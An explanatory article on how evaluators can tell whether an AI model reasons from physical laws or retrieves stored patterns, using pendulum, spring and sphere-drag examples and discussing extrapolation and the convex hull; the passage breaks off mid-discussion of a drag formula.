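# Telling first-principles reasoning apart from pattern retrieval in tests of AI scientific ability

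## Why a correct answer does not show how a model reached it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now correctly answer a large share of textbook and examination questions in science. Evaluators, the researchers who test these models, also want to know how the models arrive at their answers, because a correct answer can be reached in several ways. A model may have applied the governing law, a compact rule, such as an equation of motion, that determines what happens across a whole class of situations. It may instead have reproduced a solved problem that resembles the question, or estimated an answer from known cases on either side of it. Test results have led to conflicting opinions about whether models reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus recalls that a team at Apple dismissed the reasoning of such models as an "Illusion of Thinking",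 and that models of the same kind were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model's results, because a recalled answer is only as good as the match between the old problem and the new one. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) ties the question to what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it. The difference also matters to forecasters. Research consists largely of unsolved problems, and scores on solved problems predict progress on unsolved ones only if the model's method works on both.

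### Models, training data and tests

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Its developers do not write the rules for this by hand. They use an automatic process called training, which adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text. This text, called the training data, typically includes textbooks, research papers, lecture notes and worked solutions to homework problems.

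An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that no definition is widely accepted. In tests of scientific ability, the word usually means that the model can run code or simulated experiments and look at the results before answering.

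A detailed physical simulation can take hours or days, so engineers train a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, on data from the system and use that instead. In *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions*, Tarrus and Gisbert (2026) build simple surrogates for systems that include a pendulum and the radiation from a hot body. They choose a general formula that respects physical units and then fit its coefficients to data. The result is quick to evaluate, but it is still a fit. For the radiation curve, they describe their wave-based version as a surrogate on the interval they sampled.

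Evaluators measure how well a model has learned with a test set, which is a set of questions or cases that developers keep out of training. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models. This separation between test and training data is hard to guarantee for language models because their training data are vast and often secret. Test questions sometimes end up in the training data, a problem evaluators call contamination.

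The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. One well-known benchmark scored this way is GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology whose answers are hard to find by web search. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65 to 74 percent on it, and the best language models score above 90 percent. In their view, a high GPQA score reflects what a model has learned about known science but does not show what it could discover.

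When the answer is a number or a path through space, evaluators usually measure how far the prediction is from the true value. Some benchmarks also grade explanations against a rubric. Wiemann and colleagues do both. Their agents experiment in a simulated world, then submit a law of motion as computer code and explain it in words. An agent passes only if its code accurately predicts the motion of particles the agent has never observed and its explanation earns close to full marks. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation using a rubric that human experts wrote. The researchers score the explanation because a flexible curve can predict well without containing the law. This check is imperfect because a model can also recall an explanation.

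### A pendulum at three angles

The pendulum shows how two methods can agree on one case and disagree badly on another. Picture a small weight on a light, rigid rod of length L, swinging without friction under gravity g. If θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical, Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, give the equation of motion as

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

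In words, gravity accelerates the weight back towards its lowest point, in proportion to the sine of the angle. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in place of sin θ makes the equation easy to solve, and the solution is a swing that repeats after a time

T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

This formula does not include the size of the swing. Lima and Arun observe that almost all introductory textbooks and laboratory manuals stop at this formula because the exact period involves an integral that cannot be expressed in elementary functions. The textbooks used to train a model will therefore contain the small-swing formula far more often than any more accurate one.

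The exact period follows from conservation of energy. Suppose the weight starts from rest at an angle θ₀. Its speed at any later angle depends only on the height it has lost, so one can add up the time it spends at each angle over a quarter of a swing and multiply by four. Denker (2025), in *Classical Simple Pendulum*, gives a convenient form of the result:

T = T₀ / agM(1, cos(θ₀/2))

The term agM stands for the arithmetic-geometric mean, which is found by replacing the two numbers in the brackets with their average and the square root of their product, then repeating until the two match. For a release angle of 90°, the starting numbers are 1 and 0.7071. One round gives 0.8536 and 0.8409, and a second gives 0.8472 for both. Dividing 1 by 0.8472 gives 1.18, so the true period is 18 percent longer than the textbook one. At 10° it is only 0.2 percent longer. At 170°, where the weight starts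 almost upright and moves off very slowly, the true period is about 2.4 times the textbook value.

A model that recalls T₀ and a model that solves the equation of motion will thus give practically the same answer at 10°, and clearly different ones at 90° and 170°. There are in-between cases, though. Physicists have published many approximate corrections for larger swings, and a model may have stored one of those. Lima and Arun cite a correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), and add a logarithmic formula of their own, which they designed for swings of up to 90°. For a pendulum one metre long, the four methods give these periods in seconds:

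| Release angle | Textbook formula | Bernoulli's correction | Logarithmic formula | Exact period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 90° | 2.01 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 170° | 2.01 | 3.11 | 5.36 | 4.89 |

When the pendulum is released at 10°, we can't tell from the answer which method the model used. At 90°, the textbook formula and Bernoulli's correction give answers that are clearly wrong, but the logarithmic formula's answer is still close enough to be marked correct. Of the three angles, only 170° separates all four methods. There, even a wrong answer can help identify the method, since 5.36 seconds would suggest that the model used the logarithmic formula.

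A model that had memorised the exact formula, or even just tables of its values, could still answer a large-swing question correctly, such as one at 170°, without doing any mechanics. The formula is on the web, and Denker prints it next to tables that run from small swings to within a tiny fraction of a degree of upright. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (Gatland, 2007) lists exact values at six angles from 15° to 90°.

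How strictly an evaluator marks the answer also matters. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), a test for models that generate moving scenes, includes an item with two pendulums of equal length that start from 15° and 30°. The wider swing should take 1.3 percent longer. If a model gives both pendulums the same period, its ratio is off by only 1.3 percent, which is small compared with the 5 percent scale that the item's first score uses for error. A second score measures the increase in period itself, and equal periods earn zero on it.

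### What a pass is worth as evidence

Psychologists faced this problem in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Germany for tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. An official study in 1904 judged the horse's ability genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading small, involuntary changes of expression that told him when to stop. His earlier correct answers could not show whether he was counting or reading faces, because either ability would have produced them. Pfungst distinguished the two by testing Hans under conditions in which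 only a horse that could count would have succeeded.

Mitchell's research group has found right answers with wrong rules in AI models too. The group gave puzzles to OpenAI's o3, a model several generations old by late 2026, and to two other models of the time. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its grid.

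The likelihood ratio measures how much a pass should count as evidence. It is the probability of a result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help to choose between them. Take two imaginary models, a law-user that works from the governing law and a recaller that reproduces stored solutions. The recaller need not have seen the exact question. It can piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data, which Mitchell's essay calls "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

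The pass rates in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the law-user passes a familiar item, such as the 10° pendulum, 95 percent of the time, and the recaller passes it 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so an evaluator who began with even odds between the two explanations would end up only 51 percent confident in the law-user. If the rates on an unfamiliar item are 70 percent and 10 percent, the likelihood ratio is 7, and a pass moves the same evaluator from even odds to about 88 percent. A pass on the unfamiliar item is far better evidence even though the law-user passes it less often, perhaps because the calculation is longer and leaves more room for slips.

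With these numbers, it would take 36 straight passes on familiar items to provide as much evidence as one pass on the unfamiliar item. Even that assumes the items are independent, which they often are not. A model can use one stored formula to answer the pendulum question at 90°, 120° and 170°, so three passes on large swings may provide little more evidence than one.

A failure is also evidence of how a model reached its answer. The law-user fails the unfamiliar item 30 percent of the time and the recaller 90 percent, so a failure is three times as likely if the model is a recaller. This is still far from proof, because a model can apply the right law and still make an arithmetic mistake or misread the question.

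The recaller's pass rate on the supposedly unfamiliar item is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose one recaller in five has stored the exact large-swing formula and passes 95 percent of the time, while the rest still pass 10 percent of the time. The average rate for recallers rises to 27 percent, and the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 7 to about 2.6. Evaluators can try to lower the recaller's rate by searching the training data for the item, if they have access to that data, or by changing the physical law so that every published pendulum formula gives the wrong period.

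## What separates reasoning from laws, recall and interpolation

The law-user and the recaller are idealized cases. Most real solutions contain both applied laws and recall, so evaluators need definitions that fit a single step as well as a whole answer.

Retrieval means recalling either an answer, as when someone gives the boiling point of water at sea level without calculating it, or a procedure, which is then applied to new numbers. Interpolation means estimating an answer from known cases that surround the new one. Reasoning from laws means working out what a governing law implies for the case at hand, so that a different law or different conditions would have led to a different answer that was still correct.

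Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A student who has memorized a derivation can also produce such steps. If the student would write the same lines after the examiner changed the force in the question, the student is recalling a procedure, however logical the steps look.

A solver reasons from first principles when it works out what a law implies instead of recalling a stored result. It can still recall the law itself, such as Newton's second law, because every derivation starts from something remembered.

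A model that changes its method during training is harder to classify. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a language model first memorises answers, then learns a more general procedure for computing them, and finally discards the memorised answers. Partway through, the model contains both, so a correct answer could come from either.

### A falling block and a spring

A block of mass m falls from a height h onto an upright spring of stiffness k. How far does it compress the spring before it stops? Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave physicists and students a problem like this in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981).

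The neatest solution uses conservation of energy. The block falls through the height h before it touches the spring, and through a further distance x while compressing it. Without friction, all the energy of the fall ends up in the spring:

mg(h + x) = ½kx²

Solving for x gives

x = (mg/k)(1 + √(1 + 2kh/mg))

Suppose the block has a mass of one kilogram, falls half a metre and lands on a spring with 11 coils. The maker's table lists only two springs, one with 10 coils and a stiffness of 220 newtons per metre, the other with 12 coils and a stiffness of 183. The solver interpolates by taking the midpoint, about 202. The strength of gravity and the expression ½kx² for the energy in a spring are recalled answers, and solving the quadratic equation is a recalled procedure. The derivation consists of seeing that conservation of energy governs the fall, and that the block keeps losing height after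 it touches the spring. The spring's maximum compression is 27.4 centimetres.

Interpolation causes only a small error here. For otherwise identical springs, stiffness is inversely proportional to the number of coils, so the true value is 200, which changes the answer by only two millimetres. For a spring with 22 coils, the same law gives a stiffness of 100, while a straight line through the two table entries gives zero.

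One student in the study recalled two correct formulas, F = mg for the weight of the block and F = −kx for the push of the spring. Both contained F, so the student set them equal. With the numbers above, this gives 4.9 centimetres, which is how far the spring would compress under a block resting on it. A falling block compresses it much further. The two forces don't balance at the block's lowest point, and the student had no reason to think they did.

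### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block published a thought experiment in 1981 in which a machine gives faultless answers without any intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view grew out of Alan Turing's proposal to test machines through conversation. The argument goes as follows:

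1. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team with enough time and money could, in principle, list them all.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a string that begins with it and types out the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a string that begins with all three sentences, and so on.
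4. This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour.
5. The machine isn't intelligent. It only plays back what its programmers thought of, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its responses.

The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Block defends it with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. If so, a good enough test of behaviour could in principle detect that lack.

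The argument also applies to physics. A hypothetical list could contain every physics question of up to 200 words, including questions about worlds with different laws, with the correct answer to each. A machine that searched this list would get full marks on any test made up of such questions without applying a law.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the claim he disputes is about what intelligence is. His argument therefore holds even if no finite memory could store the list. He estimates the list's size from a figure by the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues, who put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at about 10³⁰. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, an hour of 100 sentences allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

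The memory objection matters to evaluators because they test real models, which have limited storage. A question with ten quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ versions. To store every answer, a model with a trillion parameters would have to fit 100 million answers into each parameter. If it answers randomly chosen versions correctly, it is not looking up individual answers.

Experiments also support this. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses a small model that researchers trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. In tests on ordinary games, which included the missing lines, 99.98 percent of its moves were still legal. A table of memorised games could not have done this, though Yetman considers such tests suggestive rather than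 proof of how a model works.

The objection is much weaker against a model that stores patterns. One remembered formula covers all 10²⁰ versions of a question and takes up hardly any memory. Block foresaw a similar hybrid machine, with fewer stored conversations and some conversational tricks, and argued that the tricks could only postpone the point at which memory runs out. That may be true of conversation, but a physics formula covers an unlimited number of cases with a fixed amount of memory.

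A stored pattern need not be a formula. Yetman describes a translation program that sorts words by their letter pairs. Given "kitty", a new word, the program returns the French for "kitten" because "kitty" shares most of its letter pairs with that word. The program still relies on similar spelling, which is far from a governing law, but Yetman argues that it already represents features of its input and is therefore no longer a plain lookup table.

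A learner that relies on stored patterns can handle only the inputs those patterns reach. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define this limit exactly. In their simplest task, the input is three symbols. A hidden rule turns the first two into an intermediate symbol, and another rule combines that with the third to give the output. If two opening pairs have led to the same output whenever they appeared with the same third symbol, a learner can treat them as interchangeable. The researchers define pattern matching as swapping such interchangeable pieces, and the coverage of the data as the set of inputs a learner can reach from its training examples by making these swaps.

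The researchers made up the rules at random, so that there was no deeper regularity to discover, and trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch. One model saw 10,000 of the 125,000 inputs possible with 50 symbols. It learned to answer unseen combinations inside the coverage, and did so sooner and more reliably when more training examples supported the swap. Outside the coverage, it stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long it trained.

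A model can therefore succeed on a new combination without having learned any law. Coverage depends only on the data, so a larger model doesn't extend it, although a model may generalise in other ways, such as by exploiting an algebraic regularity in the task. The researchers could compute coverage because they had built the task, but nobody can compute it for a language model trained on much of the web.

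### Scientists also work from familiar cases

If relying on stored patterns means a model isn't reasoning, physicists may not be reasoning either. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn believed that scientists learn their trade largely from solved problems, which he called exemplars. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, he recalls that physics students often read a chapter, understand it perfectly and then get stuck on the problems at the end. They usually get unstuck by seeing that a problem is like one they have already solved.

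On this account, knowing a law is only a small part of knowing how to use it. Kuhn calls Newton's second law, f = ma, a "generalization-sketch", because physicists write it differently for each type of problem. For a falling body it becomes mg = m d²s/dt², and for two connected oscillators it becomes a pair of equations. Students learn which version to write down by practicing with exemplars.

Kuhn also gives an example of a discovery made this way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and came to see the pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's ideal ones. Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum, and so found the speed of the jet without using Newton's laws. This is strong evidence that analogy can produce new science.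 But these men were carrying a compact rule from case to case, that a centre of gravity can rise only as far as it has fallen, so they were applying a law as well as recalling a case.

Philosophers accused Kuhn of making science irrational because he held that scientists rely on resemblance where others saw rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* rejects the charge because we also recognise family likenesses without following rules, which nobody considers irrational.

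Chi and colleagues studied which similarities people notice between physics problems. They gave 24 problems from a standard mechanics textbook to eight experts, who were advanced doctoral students in physics, and eight novices, who were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, each person sorted the problems into groups based on how they would solve them.

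Novices and experts both made between eight and nine groups of problems on average, but for different reasons. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems because both showed blocks on a slope. Six of the eight experts paired one of those problems with one about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

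A follow-up used 20 new problems, designed so that sorting them by appearance would often produce different groups from sorting them by governing law. In two of them, a man lowers himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a hanging block. One asks for the tension in the rope, the other for the man's speed when he reaches the ground. A novice put both in a group labelled "Always a block of some mass hanging down", while a physics professor separated them. A fourth-year physics student sorted by law but still separated force problems with springs from those with pulleys.

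The experts also drew on memory. When two of them explained how they would approach each problem, one thought of energy as soon as she read that a block fell from a height, then checked whether the rest of the question fitted. The experts remembered principles together with the conditions for using them. One said, in effect, that energy conservation works on a smooth slope, but that on a rough one the work done by friction has to be included.

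These studies were small, and the follow-up sorting results come from single individuals. Later work makes the contrast less sharp. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mainly on principles but did worse when a problem's surface features misled them, and that novices could use principles too. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task in three classes, partly with the original problems, and got results that contrast with those of 1981. Sorting also tests only how people classify problems, and a person can name the right law and still misapply it.

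### Four observable marks

An evaluator can look for the patterns in answers that the definition of reasoning from laws implies. Looking for an absence of memory wouldn't work, because people and models both use memory.

A law connects quantities such as mass and height, whatever objects they belong to. The answer to the spring problem should therefore stay the same if the block becomes a sack of rice and the sentences change order. Checking for this exposes a model that matches the wording of a stored question, but not one that recognises spring problems in any wording and always uses the same remembered formula. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Yetman gives the example of someone who consistently gets lost because they always read an accurate map with the compass reversed.

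The answer should also change correctly when the law changes. If the spring pushed back with a force cx³, where x is the compression, it would store an energy of ¼cx⁴, and the block would stop at a different point. A solver who only remembers ½kx² will get this wrong. But textbooks discuss unusual springs, so the altered law may be in a model's training data. And if the question supplies the new energy formula, the model only has to substitute it into a familiar method.

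A governing law covers a whole class of situations, so someone who applies it should succeed in more than one regime. A common shortcut for the spring problem ignores the extra distance that the block falls while compressing the spring. With a stiffness of 200, the shortcut gives 70 centimetres for a drop of five metres, close to the correct 75. If the block starts from rest just touching the spring, the shortcut gives zero, but the correct answer is 9.8 centimetres. Success at both heights rules out the shortcut, but the solver could still have stored a separate formula for each regime or recalled the full formula. The law also has limits, because a real spring stops obeying it once its coils touch.

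A fourth mark of reasoning is the ability to combine known laws in new ways. Suppose the block carries an electric charge and falls through an electric field before it lands. Someone who understands energy can add an electrical term to the equation, even if they have never seen charges and springs in one problem. Success here is limited evidence of reasoning, because Chang and colleagues' models handled new combinations by swapping familiar pieces. A solver could also succeed by following a memorised instruction to add up every form of energy.

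Block's machine would display all four marks if its list were long enough. The marks still help an evaluator because together they increase the number of answers a model would have to store. Combining ten wordings, ten force laws, ten regimes and ten added effects turns one question into 10,000, and a model that stores answers needs an entry for each. A model that stores patterns needs far fewer entries, so the marks are weaker evidence against pattern retrieval.

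### A difference of kind or of degree

Some researchers think that retrieval and reasoning are different processes. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) writes that finding approximate shortcuts is not reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that its guess is correct. Block's argument supports this view, because his machine and an intelligent speaker could give identical answers by entirely different means. The abrupt drop to chance at the edge of Chang and colleagues' coverage also supports it.

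Most of the evidence for a difference of degree comes from looking at solvers as a whole. The fourth-year student sorted problems partly by law and partly by appearance, and even the experts whom Hardiman and colleagues tested did worse when surface features were misleading. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys tests of behaviour and studies of models' inner workings, and concludes, with some qualifications, that language models do more than reproduce common patterns. In Chang and colleagues' results, success inside the coverage also rose with the amount of supporting evidence.

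The two views conflict less than they seem to. Individual steps can differ in kind, as looking up a stiffness differs from deriving an equation, but a solver takes many steps, and the share that depends on a law can range from none to nearly all. An evaluator who treats one failure on a disguised problem as proof that a model can't reason would have to conclude the same about many physicists. Evaluators learn more by measuring how quickly performance falls as problems become less familiar.

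Kambhampati's condition also allows a mixed method, in which a solver guesses from a familiar case and then checks the guess against the law. The student's answer of 4.9 centimetres would fail this check. The block loses about 5.4 joules of energy in falling to that point, but the spring would store only 0.24 joules.

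## When a test case lies outside the training data

A governing law often holds in several regimes, which are ranges of conditions where one kind of behaviour dominates, such as smooth or turbulent flow. Evaluators can therefore train a model in one regime and test it in another, called the held-out regime. Predicting a case beyond the known ones is called extrapolation. Researchers use at least four definitions of "outside the training data", so whether a case counts as extrapolation depends on the definition.

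### Four meanings of "outside"

Suppose engineers tow small balls through water and measure the drag, the force resisting their motion. They tow a ball 1 millimetre wide at speeds from 0.01 to 1 metre per second, and a ball 10 millimetres wide at speeds from 0.01 to 0.1 metres per second. They train a model on the results, then ask it for the drag on the larger ball at 1 metre per second.

The simplest definition counts a case as outside the training data if any of its variables is beyond the range in that data. This case counts as inside because the engineers tested that size and that speed, though never together. Some researchers also grade how far outside a case is. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) trains on inputs between 0 and 1, then calls inputs from 0.8 to 1.5 mild extrapolation and inputs from 1.3 to 2 strong extrapolation.

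A stricter definition uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. On a chart of size against speed, the large, fast ball lies outside the hull because no training case was both large and fast. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes how researchers have used the hull to mark where they can trust a trained model.

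Statisticians often ask instead how probable a case is under the training distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes interpolation as prediction in regions where training data are dense enough. A 5-millimetre ball towed at 0.05 metres per second is inside the hull but falls in a gap, because the engineers tested only two sizes. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) sorts test points into interpolation and extrapolation by estimating how dense the training data are in each area.

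Under the last definition, which is physical, a case is outside the training data if a different kind of behaviour dominates there. Distance can be a poor guide to this, since water is normally liquid at 1°C but ice at −1°C. This definition usually matters most to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has a governing law, and it is the only one of the four that requires some knowledge of the physics.

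### The convex hull in many dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Each variable counts as one dimension, so a small image with 784 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. They cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if

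N > 2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly falls outside if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points.

The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5 percent of the radius contains 99.4 percent of the volume, so nearly every point is close to the surface and has few others beyond it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this fact to argue that models of such data have to extrapolate.

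Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took a network trained on photographs and examined small random subsets of the 512 dimensions in its internal representation. With 10 dimensions, 90 percent of test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. The share dropped to 26 percent with 20 dimensions and 1 percent with 30. Networks of that time already classified such images well, so the researchers concluded that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail.

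The hull definition is therefore too strict to be useful for data with many variables, because it puts almost every test case outside. The range definition is too loose. With 10,000 training points, the chance that a new value of one variable is the highest or lowest so far is 2 in 10,001. With 100 variables, at most 2 percent of new cases from the same source will fall outside the range of at least one variable, so at least 98 percent count as inside.

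Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to this argument in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. Images have many pixels, but they may vary in only a few important ways. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the internal activity of small image classifiers, and found that four or eight numbers were enough to preserve their accuracy. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half were inside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. In most experiments, distance from the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether an image was in the hull.

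In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) thinks both sides are probably right, since a prediction can be outside the hull of the raw data but inside the hull of the compressed data. Both sides agree that whether a case lies inside the raw data's hull doesn't predict accuracy. That hull is still useful for physics problems with two or three variables, as long as the evaluator names the variables.

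### Why data alone cannot settle the answer

Extrapolation is ill-posed, meaning the data don't determine a single answer. If a curve fits the training data, adding a second curve that is zero throughout the training range gives a sum that fits equally well, whatever the second curve does beyond that range. To choose between the original curve and the sum, a learner has to assume something about the world, such as a governing law or a limit on how suddenly things can change.

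Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, calculate how far one assumption can take a learner. They assume that the unknown function is holomorphic, a strict form of smoothness that lets mathematicians continue a function beyond the stretch where they know it. For functions of one variable sampled between −1 and 1, they cite an earlier result that fitted polynomials can predict as far as a distance ω, provided that

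ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ

Here ρ measures how far the function stays smooth for complex inputs. For the hump-shaped function 1/(1 + x²), ρ is about 2.41, so the limit is about 1.41. Even within that limit, small errors in the data can grow exponentially as the degree of the polynomials increases.

Extrapolation is more promising for some functions of many variables. Adcock and colleagues prove that if a function becomes smoother from one variable to the next, the error can keep shrinking as data accumulate, even when every test case lies outside the training range. Neural networks improved in this way in their experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with a fluid-flow problem. But the proof assumes that the function is holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness, and they note that some scientific problems don't satisfy this strong assumption.

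### What small neural networks do beyond their data

A neural network is made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a fixed curve. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) studied small networks that use one of two S-shaped curves: tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or the sigmoid, which levels off at 0 and 1.

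They sort functions by the differential equations that the functions satisfy. An oscillation, for example, needs an equation of at least second order. Their informal Proposition 1 concerns a model f whose building blocks lack variety in this sense. For any tolerance ε and any distance M, there is a smooth function g such that

Σ|Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)| ≤ ε and max|f − g| > M for every setting of the model

The function g fits the training data as closely as we like, but somewhere it is further than M from anything the model can produce. We can construct g by taking a smooth curve through the data and adding a large multiple of a function that is zero at every data point and that the model can't reproduce. Increasing the multiple widens the gap between the curve and the model without limit and doesn't change the fit to the data.

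Dakhmouche and Gorji prove only the linear case, in which all the building blocks solve the same linear differential equation. Their proof has a gap, because its correction at the data points can be too small, but the argument above avoids this. The linear case excludes tanh networks with adjustable weights but includes polynomials of up to degree five, so the problem isn't peculiar to neural networks. The proposition also shows only that there is a function the model gets badly wrong, and that function may not occur in nature.

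Their second result applies directly to tanh and sigmoid networks. As the input grows, each unit in the first layer levels off, so the inputs to the next layer hardly change and the network's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. How soon this happens depends on the weights. A tanh unit with a weight of 1 is almost flat by an input of 5, but one with a weight of 0.01 is still rising at 100. The network's output may therefore keep changing for some distance past the training interval.

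*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) gave an earlier proof that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant as the input grows. It also proved that the output of a ReLU network, another common type, approaches a straight line, so neither type can continue a sine wave indefinitely. These theorems cover networks that turn an input into an output in one pass. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) found that recurrent networks, which feed their own predictions back in, extrapolate reasonably well when the recent past is a reliable guide to what comes next. Language models also generate their answers step by step, so the flattening result does not apply directly to them.

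Dakhmouche and Gorji then built a modified network by adding together smaller networks of different depths. They trained it and a standard network on four simple functions, and measured the average squared error beyond the training interval:

| Function | Standard network | Modified network | Standard ÷ modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 | 14 |
| Complex periodic | 1.592 | 0.416 | 3.8 |
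| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 | 1.5 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 | 0.24 |

The biggest improvement was on the sine, where the standard network had done very badly. For comparison, always guessing zero on a sine wave of height 1 would give an error of at most 1. On tanh, the standard network did better than the modified one, probably because tanh levels off, as the standard network's output does.

This is a small study, with four functions of one variable and networks only three layers deep. The table gives averages but not the variation between runs, which can be large. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a network 1,000 times on one noisy curve, changing only the random starting weights. Every run fitted the training data well, but errors on a test that included extrapolation ranged from 29 to 185. The modified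 network is also made of sigmoid units, so its output must eventually flatten too. On real electricity data, it reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest.

### A sphere in slow and fast flow

With the drag on a sphere, physicists know both the governing law and the correct answer outside the slow-flow data. They describe the flow by its Reynolds number,

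Re = ud/ν

where u is the speed of the sphere through the fluid, d is its diameter and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, its resistance to flowing relative to its density. NASA's *Drag of a Sphere* explains the Reynolds number as the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. The drag force F also has a version without units, the drag coefficient, which Feng (2026), in *Fluid drag on a sphere at finite Reynolds number*, defines as

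C = 8F/(πd²ρu²)

where ρ is the density of the fluid. In very slow flow, viscosity dominates and the force is 3πρνdu, according to a teaching page from Princeton University. Putting this into the definition gives

C = 8(3πρνdu)/(πd²ρu²) = 24ν/(ud) = 24/Re

A learner trained on slow flow could find this formula and fit its data almost perfectly. At Re = 1000, the formula predicts a drag coefficient of 0.024, but Feng reports that experiments consistently give about 0.46, roughly 19 times as much. At that Reynolds number, the flow has separated from the back of the sphere and left a wide wake, which NASA identifies as a source of high drag.

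No learner could have worked this out from ordinary slow-flow measurements. Feng discusses a formula that Klyachko fitted to experiments in 1934:

C = (24/Re)(1 + Re^(2/3)/6)

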